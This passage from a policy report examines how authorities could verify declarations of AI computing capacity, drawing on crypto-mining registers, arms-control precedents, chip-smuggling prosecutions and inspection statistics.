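Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) describes the lawsuit that followed. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued on 22 February. The next day, a court blocked the survey for them and the association's members. Within three days the government had withdrawn it for everyone, and on 1 March the parties settled. The EIA agreed to destroy all the answers, including any that arrived later, and to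 consult the public before collecting similar data.

The dispute was partly about procedure. The agency had justified the emergency by arguing that a rising Bitcoin price might encourage more mining while a cold spell was already straining the grid. The plaintiffs replied that miners are among the first customers to cut their power use in such conditions. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Persuades Energy Dept. to Halt Unlawful Emergency Demand for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2024), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, also called the information sensitive.

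The miners had commercial and political objections too. Lee Bratcher, the association's president, complained that the government had promised to publish business information and had threatened criminal penalties, according to Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024). Members of Congress had earlier called for a "mandatory disclosure regime" for miners' emissions and energy use, so miners had reason to expect that their answers would be used to argue for regulating them.

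As of April 2026, the EIA had not tried again to survey the mining industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). For its planned survey of data centres, the agency has chosen the slower process of public consultation.

Miners have been more willing to give information when they gain from it. The Texas grid operator has a programme for large customers that can cut their demand at peak times. Miners are major participants, and by early 2024 up to 1,530 MW of large loads had enrolled. Owners have to tell the state how much electricity they expect to need over the next five years. In return, miners can avoid high peak prices, resell electricity, and sometimes be paid for being ready to switch off.

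### Registers in Iran, Russia and Malaysia

Iran has required miners to obtain a licence since 2019. Licensed miners had to pay far more for electricity than households, whose supply the state subsidises heavily, so registering could ruin the business. In May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani said that about 85 per cent of mining in the country was unlicensed. If that is a share of electricity use, unlicensed miners used almost six times as much as licensed miners. He was announcing a four-month ban on all mining, including by licensed miners, after a series of blackouts. The authorities searched for unlicensed miners by looking for unusual electricity use and offering rewards for tips.

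Since November 2024 Russia has required mining businesses to register with the tax service. Individuals don't have to register if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of about 8 kW, which is enough to run six H100s. In mid-2025 a deputy finance minister, Ivan Chebeskov, said that only about 30 per cent of miners had registered. Registering makes miners visible to the tax authorities and may also mean they lose access to cheap household electricity.

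Both percentages are officials' estimates of an activity that people were hiding, and they may not measure the same thing. They still suggest that only a minority will obey a legal duty to register when registration is expensive and the chance of being caught seems low. Mining also appears to have continued in China after it banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021. Cambridge data placed 21 per cent of Bitcoin mining there that December, according to the Congressional Research Service, though that figure is uncertain too because miners can disguise their location online.

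Malaysia has relied on finding stolen electricity instead of a dedicated register of miners. Mining itself is legal, but some miners connect their machines ahead of the meter to avoid paying. Its energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the national utility had found more than 13,000 premises doing this since 2020. The utility uses smart meters to find discrepancies, and drones with thermal cameras help narrow the search to a building. The basic calculation is:

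unexplained electricity = electricity leaving the substation − customers' metered use − normal line losses

This calculation can find much smaller sites than a regional total can. If a substation supplies 10 MW and the utility knows the normal losses to within 1 per cent of that, a theft of 100 kW would stand out. That is enough to power about 30 modern mining machines or 77 H100s, and a site that small is practically invisible in satellite images. But the calculation finds only unpaid electricity, so it would miss a developer that hides an AI cluster behind an ordinary company name and pays its bills.

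### What an AI register could borrow

AI facilities are easier to measure than xenon sources in one important respect, because an inspector can put a meter at the site. A xenon station receives a mixture of gas from many plants after days of travel. Weak data about one AI site therefore don't spoil the calculation for another. The inspector loses this advantage if she searches a whole region's electricity demand, because every load missing from the register adds to the same total of unexplained demand.

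For that kind of search, the xenon results suggest that an authority should obtain the location and approximate average load of every large site before it asks a few cooperative companies for readings every minute. Detailed readings are more useful for checking what a known site is doing. An AI operator could also adopt STAX's compromise on secrecy by sending processed power readings to a restricted repository without handing over its job logs or model weights.

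Standard profiles could help inspectors assess sites whose operators share no data. In *Applications in nuclear explosion monitoring using predictive source models for radioxenon discharges*, Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues use stack emissions data to model typical releases from medical isotope plants and power stations. An inspectorate could build similar profiles of ordinary data centres, smelters and hospitals using data from volunteers. A profile would be less reliable if a site's operator was trying to match it.

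The xenon studies don't test that kind of deception. The producers shared their data voluntarily, and nobody suspected them of testing nuclear weapons. Eslinger, Bowyer and colleagues point out that producers have no financial incentive to cut their emissions. But sharing data is probably cheaper than installing better filters, and it helps a producer show that a suspicious signal came from medical work. The errors in these studies therefore come from weather models, instruments and missing sources. An AI inspectorate would have to add a margin for false declarations, which it couldn't estimate from the xenon results.

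Mining better shows how businesses behave when a declaration costs them money. An AI register would probably attract a larger number of honest operators if registration brought a faster grid connection or permission to buy chips, and if their data stayed confidential. Large AI developers also have more to lose than small miners, because they depend on chip suppliers, investors and customers who could refuse to deal with an unregistered company. These incentives would do little to persuade a government to declare a cluster it wanted to keep secret for military reasons.

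AI also lacks a public total of computing speed like Bitcoin's. Bitcoin miners announce their winning answers to the whole network, which lets outsiders estimate the miners' combined speed even if every miner hides its address. AI developers can keep both a training run and its result secret. The closest substitute is the number of chips produced, which doesn't show how many are running.

The American survey also shows that an authority needs a secure legal basis before it collects declarations. Within weeks, the EIA lost the answers it had received and the rest of a six-month series. If an AI agreement depended on declarations soon after signing, governments would have to settle the powers, penalties and confidentiality rules beforehand.

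## Gaps in declarations: thresholds, exemptions and splitting

Even a register with secure legal powers can miss a lot of computing without anyone lying. The rule may not cover the computing, it may have started after the last report, or each company involved may think another has to declare it. A developer may also have deliberately kept every part of a project below the limit. Some of these gaps leave a residual that an analyst can ask about, but others do not.

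### Thresholds set for another purpose

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe training thresholds as a way to pre-select models that may be dangerous. The computation used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the EU's AI Act counts the computation used to run a finished model towards the threshold.

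Suppose a company uses 50,000 H100s to answer customers' requests and never trains a large model. It has nothing to notify under the AI Act, but its chips draw about 65 MW. If an analyst built her baseline from AI Act notifications alone, all 65 MW would end up in the residual, and she would spend time investigating a company that had followed the law. This gap is visible because it increases the residual, and a register of buildings, like the EU's, can close it.

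### Exemptions

Military and intelligence agencies are the most likely to get an exemption. Suppose a country has acquired a million AI chips and its armed forces, which don't have to declare theirs, hold 40,000. The chip balance will then be 40,000 short every year, and inspectors will expect this because of the exemption. If the government also set up a secret cluster of 10,000 chips, the shortfall would rise to 50,000, but inspectors couldn't tell that anything was wrong because they don't know how many chips the armed forces have.

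An exemption for trade secrets can remove the residual entirely. If an operator may withhold the types and numbers of its chips, extra chips at that site won't show up in the declarations, just as they don't show up in today's energy registers.

Under the draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sensitive sites stay on the register, but inspection methods can vary. A military data centre might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. According to the commentary, other countries may see this as unfair.

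The treaty body could also allow training above the general limit for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. This should weaken the baseline less than a blanket exemption would, because the body would still oversee the training and could include it in the baseline.

### Changes between reports

Under the same draft, states would file their first register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. That is frequent by the standards of existing law, but AI sites grow quickly. A site that doubles its computing over a year grows by 19 per cent in 90 days. If it drew 130 MW at the last update and kept using the same kind of chips, it would draw about 154 MW just before the next update. The meter would show an excess of 24 MW, well outside the 10 per cent margin for a site with a full declaration, until the new figures arrived.

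Chips that arrive after one update and leave before the next would never appear in the register, though monthly meter readings might reveal them.

Different reporting dates also cause errors when chips are sold. If the seller reports at the end of March and the buyer at the end of May, both will count chips sold in April. If the buyer reports in March and the seller in May, neither will count them. Requiring everyone to report their holdings on the same date would solve this, except for chips in transit.

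Scher and colleagues would also require 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and the treaty body would have to approve the transfer. An inspectorate could use these notices to keep the register up to date between reports, so most remaining discrepancies would come from violations or emergency moves.

### Who has to declare?

The owner, operator and user of a cluster may be different companies, as in the colocation sites described earlier, and may be in different countries. Under the draft treaty, each state must report large training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". If a developer in one country trains a model on chips it rents in another, its government might expect the host country to report the run, since the chips are there. The host might reply that its cloud company only rented out the machines.

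If neither reports the run, the power data won't reveal the omission, because the chips are on the host's register. Only an account of the chip-hours would reveal it.

The draft is clearer about banned research. If a company in one country employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, each of the three states must stop the part that happens on its territory. A rule for declarations could be similarly explicit, for example by requiring the developer to declare the run and the chips' owner to confirm it.

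### Splitting a project

Splitting means dividing a project among sites, accounts or providers so that each part stays below the threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call it compute structuring, after structuring in finance, where people break up a large cash payment to avoid a report to the authorities.

If the developer splits the project across rented chips, no site shows a residual, because each cloud company has a paying customer and a normal electricity bill. If it buys the chips and spreads them over small sites of its own, a chip balance may show that they are missing, but each site's power readings will look like those of an ordinary building.

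Lawmakers can make splitting illegal, but someone still has to notice that the parts belong together. Scher and colleagues would count chips that work together over a network as a cluster, wherever they are, and would forbid owners from splitting up their chips to avoid registration.

Seferis and Fist's proposal gives that job to the cloud companies. It rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
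- They can record the chips, duration, energy use and network traffic of each job without seeing the customer's code or data.
- They check who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, using customer identifiers instead of names if necessary.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a slower run would produce an outdated one.

Cloud companies already collect most of this information but share little of it. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate, although companies could begin voluntarily.

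Detection has two stages. First, a program marks a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed or the bandwidth between its servers is above a set value. The value for total computation is much lower than the legal limit, for example 10^24 operations where the law sets 10^26, so that the program also picks up the pieces of a larger run. Second, the program adds up each customer's marked jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the sum exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to reach it in a few years, an inspector reviews them.

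Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. They reason through the ways a developer could split a run, but they don't test the program on real jobs, so there is no measured detection or false-alarm rate. They identify one case in which it would fail: if developers learn to train the parts of a frontier model with almost no communication between them.

The speed test may contribute more to detection than the search for pieces of split jobs. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 2,600 H100s at 40 per cent of peak. Any customer using that many chips would be inspected, even if it were only running a chatbot. In practice, the scheme would produce a useful list of large customers, but inspectors would still have to find out what each one was doing. Because the scheme adds up jobs by customer, it also depends on identity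 checks that can link companies with the same hidden owner. It doesn't cover developers that own their chips.

### Clusters too small to register

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found through simulations that a developer could exceed some legal training limits, at extra cost, using only clusters below the proposed registration sizes. Most of the countermeasures he recommends exploit the fact that a split project needs more chips, buildings and people than a single data centre.

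Rahman would start by changing how the law measures a cluster. Thresholds have so far counted only operations per second, but training also needs memory to hold the model, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. He therefore recommends registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). He estimates that this would raise the hardware cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half and require around five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Scher and colleagues' draft now includes the memory limit. The burden on legitimate users should be small, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes.

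A chip registry works well against splitting, because an inefficient project has to obtain more chips without anyone recording them. A trusted server could also check a registered chip's location by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Existing chips lack this feature and many can't get it through an update, so a developer could still add old, unregistered chips to a project.

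Rahman's third group of measures uses a split project's spending and staff to detect it. A split project big enough to matter costs millions to billions of dollars, so auditors could look for unexplained purchases of chips, rent and equipment, as they do in money-laundering cases. The project also needs staff to install and repair machines in many places, and any of them could report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill passed by the US Senate, would pay for tips about violations of chip export controls. Rahman would extend such payments to tips about unauthorised training runs.

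The table gives his own ratings of several countermeasures. They are judgements, not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
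| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

None of the measures gets a high rating against states. A government can control its own registry and punish people who talk to foreigners, so other countries would have to add intelligence work and inspections. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites together because evidence from one may expose the others, and because a project can survive losing a single site.

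### Does splitting matter yet?

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about splitting training across sites are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even if they combine several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know who rents large numbers of chips. Anyone else would struggle to get the chips and would have to lay a conspicuous amount of fibre-optic cable between sites.

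The argument about cables has weakened because newer training methods send much less data between sites. The article's example of a model trained this way has 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas Rahman cites one with 72 billion. Even that model is far from the frontier, and Rahman has to extrapolate from it to his larger cases, which need about a hundred times more computing. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning needs less communication than other training and may make splitting easier.

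Concentrated chip ownership is good protection for monitoring frontier models, since each new one needs more chips than almost anyone has. It protects a fixed limit such as Scher and colleagues' 10^24 FLOP much less well, because many smaller companies could reach it. Few developers would accept a much higher hardware bill to avoid current laws, which mostly require reports and safety measures, and Rahman agrees that the cost is unattractive today. A ban on large training runs would give developers more reason to pay that cost. Concentration also gives little protection if one of the dozen owners, or its government, is breaking the rules.

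### How low should the threshold be?

Lowering the registration threshold is the obvious response to splitting, but banking shows that a low threshold can produce many reports that investigators rarely use. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. The government set this limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, counts about 167 million reports in ten years. Law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4 per cent of them through the main database. Adjusted for inflation, the limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023, which would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent.

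Most reports concern small cases because small cases are so common. According to GAO, doubling the $10,000 limit would have removed 65 per cent of the cash reports in 2018, those for sums between $10,000 and $20,000. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) had already found that the volume of reports made analysis difficult, expensive and slow. An unread cash report can still be useful later, when an investigator searches for a name, but an inspectorate that subtracts declared compute from observed compute has to process every declaration.

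More filers would mean more errors. In the EU's first round of data-centre reporting, the consultants rated about 77 per cent of the sites as reliable. If the same share applied elsewhere and each remaining site needed one follow-up question, a register of 1,325 sites above 10 MW would require about 300 questions, and one of 30,000 sites above 0.1 MW would require about 7,000. The small sites would include university laboratories, hospitals and start-ups with no staff to spare for the paperwork, so their error rate might well be higher.

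As chips get faster, a fixed threshold based on computing power covers smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because few individuals own that many. But a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips is already as fast as about 18 H100s, which puts it over the threshold. Raising the threshold isn't a simple solution, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to get the same result, which is a reason to lower it.

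Scher and colleagues also consider introducing a low threshold in stages. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would declare them within ten days, owners of more than 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller owners later. This would give inspectors time to prepare but also give states more time to hide chips.

Another option is to add up each owner's chips across all sites. An owner with 200 clusters of 15 H100s is below the limit at every site but has 3,000 chips in total. American banks have had to combine related cash transactions since 1987 to catch similar splitting. GAO found that some banks were unsure which transactions to combine, and that some investigators found large combined reports on unrelated people of little use. A rule for chips would therefore need a clear definition of common ownership.

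The right registration threshold also depends on the training limit that the register supports. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs more than nine months to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of about that size, combined with a rule on owners' totals, would be reasonable there. The same cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so a treaty with that limit needs a much lower threshold. Most of the data on small clusters would then be better collected from chip sellers than from tens of thousands of users.

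## False declarations and declared sites used as cover

A false declaration can do more damage than a missing one, because an analyst will probably remove a site from her search list once its owner has registered it as something harmless.

Suppose a country has ten hidden AI sites and their owners have registered four of them as cold stores. An analyst who searches only undeclared buildings can find at most six, however good her satellite images are. In general:

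share of hidden sites found = s × (1 − q) + r × q

Here q is the share of hidden sites that their owners have declared as harmless, s is the chance that the search finds an undeclared site, and r is the chance that checks on declared sites expose a false declaration. If nobody checks declared sites, r is zero and the share found can't exceed 1 − q. With q at 40 per cent and s at 90 per cent, the analyst should then expect to find 5.4 of the ten sites. Checks that exposed a fifth of the false declarations would raise this to 6.2.

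Violators can also compare the two chances. Registering a site falsely is safer when a false entry is less likely to be caught than an unregistered site is to be found (r < s), so a better search may push violators onto the register. This is a drawback of registering smelters, hospitals and cold stores, and some of the effort the register saves has to go into checking its entries.

### Four kinds of false declaration

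| False statement | Example | Effect on the baseline | Evidence outside the declarer's control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understated capacity | A site has 98,500 H100s and declares 90,000 | Leaves 11 MW unexplained, unless the operator also exaggerates its overheads | Utility's meter, chip makers' sales records |
| False purpose | An owner registers an AI cluster as a cold store | No residual if the declared power is right | Chip deliveries, absence of refrigerated lorries |
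| Overstated legitimate demand | An operator reports 60 million chip-hours of customers' work when the true figure is 50 million | The chip-hours add up | Customers' own records, network traffic |
| False end user | A buyer claims to hold chips that it has sent abroad | The chip balance adds up | Payments, shipping records, tests of the chips |

Only understated capacity normally leaves a residual, because the other false declarations fill the gap that an inspector would otherwise ask about. In the third example, the 10 million invented chip-hours would be enough for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed, which is more than the EU's notification threshold.

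A false purpose and overstated demand both rely on cover activity, which can be genuine or pretended. Genuine cover is hard to dispute because most of the declaration is true. An inspector who visits a cloud data centre will find real customers, and the operator only has to exaggerate how much they use. Pretended cover uses no chips, but some of the traces that the real activity would leave will be missing. For example, a site declared as a cold store that draws 10 MW should receive a lot of food. Inspectors should therefore look for evidence of the declared activity other than heat and electricity use.

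### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Iraq accepted IAEA safeguards in 1972. It declared a nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, including research reactors and their fuel. Inspectors visited about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place as late as November 1990. They had no routine access to other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment. The scientists also irradiated undeclared uranium in a declared reactor and extracted a few grams of plutonium from it. The centre's legitimate research gave Iraq a reason to have specialists, equipment and deliveries there.

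Iraq's secret nuclear programme lasted about a decade. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear material and facilities. Iraq left the enrichment programme out of its first declarations. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a site they were trying to enter, and on 7 July Iraq admitted the programme. Iraq did not disclose a separate plan to make a bomb from the safeguarded reactor fuel until 1995, after a senior official defected.

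In February 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that inspectors could request special inspections at undeclared locations. The board also asked states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule had let states wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived.

Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration much faster. In May 1992 the country reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and had laboratories analyse the dust. One form of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and separation removes the americium that has built up, so the ratio of the two gives the approximate date of separation. The samples indicated several operations between 1989 and 1991.

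Inspectors had this evidence within months. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste, and American satellite images of those sites helped persuade its board. North Korea refused, then announced in March that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The samples showed that North Korea's report was wrong, but not how much more plutonium the country had. Similarly, an AI inspector who found that the model weights on a chip matched no declared run would know that something was missing from the declaration, but not how large it was.

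Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed and destroyed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, set up a team in April 2014 to check the rest of the declaration. Samples contained traces of nerve agents or their ingredients that Syria hadn't declared at the sampled sites. Syria amended its declaration at least 17 times, often after inspectors confronted it with a discrepancy.

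When the Assad government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were still unresolved. The next year, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the weapons programme, far more than Syria had declared. In 2018, the convention's members gave the OPCW the power to identify the users of chemical weapons, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, both without changing the convention's text.

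In Iraq, inspectors measured what the state had declared and for years got the answer they expected. In North Korea, they also measured the age of the plutonium, which the country's report implied but didn't state. Inspectors of an AI cluster could likewise compare the site's declared history with the wear on its cooling equipment or the volume of data that customers received.

### The Additional Protocol

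The IAEA's main response to Iraq and North Korea was the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Besides declaring its nuclear material, a state that adopts the protocol must describe every building on a nuclear site, report research related to nuclear fuel even if no nuclear material is involved, and list factories that make certain specialised equipment.

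The protocol also widens access. Inspectors can normally go to any place on a declared nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can take environmental samples and, under certain conditions, visit other locations to resolve an inconsistency. The state can protect trade secrets through managed access, for example by covering a piece of equipment, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

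A version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol for AI would require operators to describe every building on a campus, including those without AI chips, and suppliers to report their sales of specialised cooling and network equipment. A false account of a building's purpose would then have to be consistent with several other companies' declarations. But the protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but North Korea, whose false report helped to create the rule, never has and so isn't bound by it.

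### Nvidia servers with false end users

The best-documented cases involving AI chips relied on false end-user papers. Until recently, American exporters could ship advanced chips to several countries in Southeast Asia without a licence, but not to China. A buyer who falsely named a customer in Malaysia could therefore avoid a licence application that the government would probably have refused.

One case has led to convictions. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified paperwork about the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million of the scheme's funding came from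 China, which didn't fit the declared customers. Prosecutors had charged two other men in the same operation, but neither had been convicted at the time of the announcement.

The second case is much larger, and most of it is still alleged. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone.

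Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), about a separate indictment, mentions an order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. At that price, and with eight chips per server, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s, which would draw 19 MW in a data centre. If the Southeast Asian company had declared these chips as its own, a chip balance would have shown none missing.

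Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas, and that Sun and others prepared some of them for a later Commerce Department inspection, with matching serial-number labels. A count alone therefore can't confirm that the declared servers are present.

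The Justice Department didn't say in its announcement what started the investigation. The evidence it described includes encrypted messages about where in China to send the servers and surveillance footage of the replicas being relabelled.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports. His plea doesn't prove the charges against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, or Chang, who remains at large. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which cut ties with all three men.

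In a case from August 2025, investigators could also check export papers against payments. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* alleges that a California company, ALX Solutions, received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China but none from the firms in Singapore and Malaysia to which it supposedly exported chips. The Sun Malaysia adds that American officers in Singapore couldn't confirm that a $28 million order had arrived, and that the customer on the invoice didn't exist at its stated address.

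In November 2026, the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Naming a local customer in one of these countries will no longer avoid a licence application, though an applicant can still give false information.

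### Sources that have to agree

The most general remedy is to accept a declaration only if several independent sources support it. If each source had a 50 per cent chance of contradicting a false declaration, three sources would all fail to contradict it only one time in eight.

This works only if the sources are independent. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the same group controlled the purchase papers, the warehouse and the serial-number labels, so together they provided about as much evidence as one source. A bank record would have been better, because the bank had no part in the scheme. Wasil and colleagues mention a bank's suspicious-activity report that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds.

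Inspectors could also test the hardware directly, without relying on the paperwork. They could choose servers at random, switch them on and run a short program that only the declared type of chip could finish in time. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse were replicas, testing 30 would find at least one replica about 96 per cent of the time.

The timing of checks also matters, because a check after delivery may only establish that the goods have gone. Under Blue Lantern, an American arms export programme that Wasil and colleagues suggest as a model, officials can check a buyer before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. In another 2026 indictment, employees of a chip maker, probably Nvidia, allegedly became suspicious of an order for 232 servers worth $62 million. The seller put the order on hold and refunded the buyer's partial payment, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three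 In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Prosecutors allege that the buyer then requested 500 H100s for a different Thai company, with a certificate naming that company as the end user. Vetting therefore has to follow the people behind an order as well as the company named on it.

Baker and colleagues apply the same principle to a whole verification system. The system has six layers, and a full version of any one of them should be able to verify compliance on its own. Until the technical layers are ready, an inspectorate would have to rely mostly on people, records and visits.

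### Random inspections

An inspectorate can't visit every declared site, but it can choose some at random. If it visits n of N declared sites and F of them have false declarations, the chance of visiting at least one false site is:

1 − C(N − F, n) ÷ C(N, n)

If 5 of 100 declared sites are false and inspectors visit 20 sites chosen at random, they miss all five only when those five are among the 80 sites they don't visit. The chance of that is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or 32 per cent, so they have a 68 per cent chance of visiting at least one false site.

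| Visits among 100 declared sites | Chance of visiting a false site if 5 are false | Chance of exposing one if a visit works half the time | Chance of visiting the false site if only 1 is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 42% | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 68% | 41% | 20% |
| 45 | 95% | 72% | 45% |

The third column is probably more realistic than the second. A visit should easily expose a cluster registered as a cold store, but it may reveal nothing unusual at a site whose operator overstates its customers' demand. Repeating the draw helps if the false declarations stay in place. Two independent rounds of 20 visits have a 90 per cent chance of including a false site, and three rounds have a 97 per cent chance.

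Random visits are much less likely to find a false site on a long register. In the earlier search for hidden data centres, a register with 95 per cent coverage listed 1,235 harmless sites. If it also listed one false site, 20 random visits would have a 1.6 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors should first use cheap remote evidence to rule out obviously harmless sites, such as a smelter with regular shipments of ore, and then choose at random from the rest. If 100 sites remained, including the false one, 20 visits would have a 20 per cent chance of including it.

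The operator must not be able to predict or influence the draw. After the declarations are final, each side could contribute a secret random number, and they could use the sum to select the sites. Both would have to commit to their numbers before revealing them, so that neither could adjust its own to suit the other's.

### Challenge inspections

In a challenge inspection, one party names a site that it suspects and inspectors go there at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request one. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team arrives in the country, and may take up to 108 hours after the arrival to let the team inside the site's perimeter. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop an inspection that it considers abusive, but only with a three-quarters majority.

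No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had used its right to request a challenge inspection by 2025, even against Syria. A request reveals what the accuser knows, and an inspection that finds nothing makes the suspect look innocent. A right that nobody uses probably deters very little, so an AI treaty might do better with a small yearly quota of inspections that need no accusation.

Four and a half days also gives an operator ample time to destroy computing evidence, since it can stop a training job and delete the files in minutes. Removing 10,000 H100s is harder, because they fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes, but a prepared crew might manage it. The heavy power and cooling equipment would probably remain. Challenge inspections are therefore better for exposing a false purpose or a hidden hall than for finding out what declared chips did the week before, unless inspectors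 have already installed a meter or other recording device.

A state can refuse an inspection, as North Korea did. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation, and that inspectors can treat it as a sign of something worse. The other parties then have grounds to respond even though they don't know what was in the building.

### Rewards for insiders

If each person who knows about a false declaration has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63 per cent with 100 such people and 10 per cent with ten. A reward should make each person more likely to report, but protection for informants and their families may matter more than the money.

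How many people know about a false declaration depends on the kind of lie. An electrician would notice thousands of servers in a supposed cold store, but would have no idea that one of the jobs running at a declared AI data centre was prohibited. Tips are therefore more likely to expose false purposes and missing chips than overstated demand, which only a few managers and engineers may understand. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the easiest layers to set up, but think their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A senior official's defection prompted Iraq's late disclosures in 1995, but an inspectorate can't plan for a defection.

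Rewards also attract mistaken or malicious tips. Paying only for information that leads to a confirmed violation, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, limits this problem but makes informants wait for their reward.

### Penalties and corrections

A company that cares only about money will gain from a false declaration unless:

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from cheating

The maximum fine for Hao Global was twice its gross gain from the offence. If the company kept the gain, that fine would deter a purely financial offender only if the chance of punishment was above 50 per cent. If the court also confiscated the gain, the threshold would fall to about 33 per cent. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, and not every detection leads to a conviction. Even at a 25 per cent chance of punishment, the total penalty would have to be more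 than four times the gain to deter such an offender.

Individuals have to weigh the risk of prison. American export-control offences carry up to 20 years, but actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026 a court sentenced one defendant to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). A large AI company might worry more about losing access to new chips than about a fine, and a chip maker can cut off sales quickly. Nvidia stopped selling to the Singaporean company Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month that officials inspected it. In November 2026 the government's statement on its investigation still announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

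None of this is easy to apply to states. A government may value a secret military cluster more than anything the other parties could take from it. Syria kept its voting rights for more than seven years after its first declaration. Detection would still be useful, because the other parties could then stop restraining themselves.

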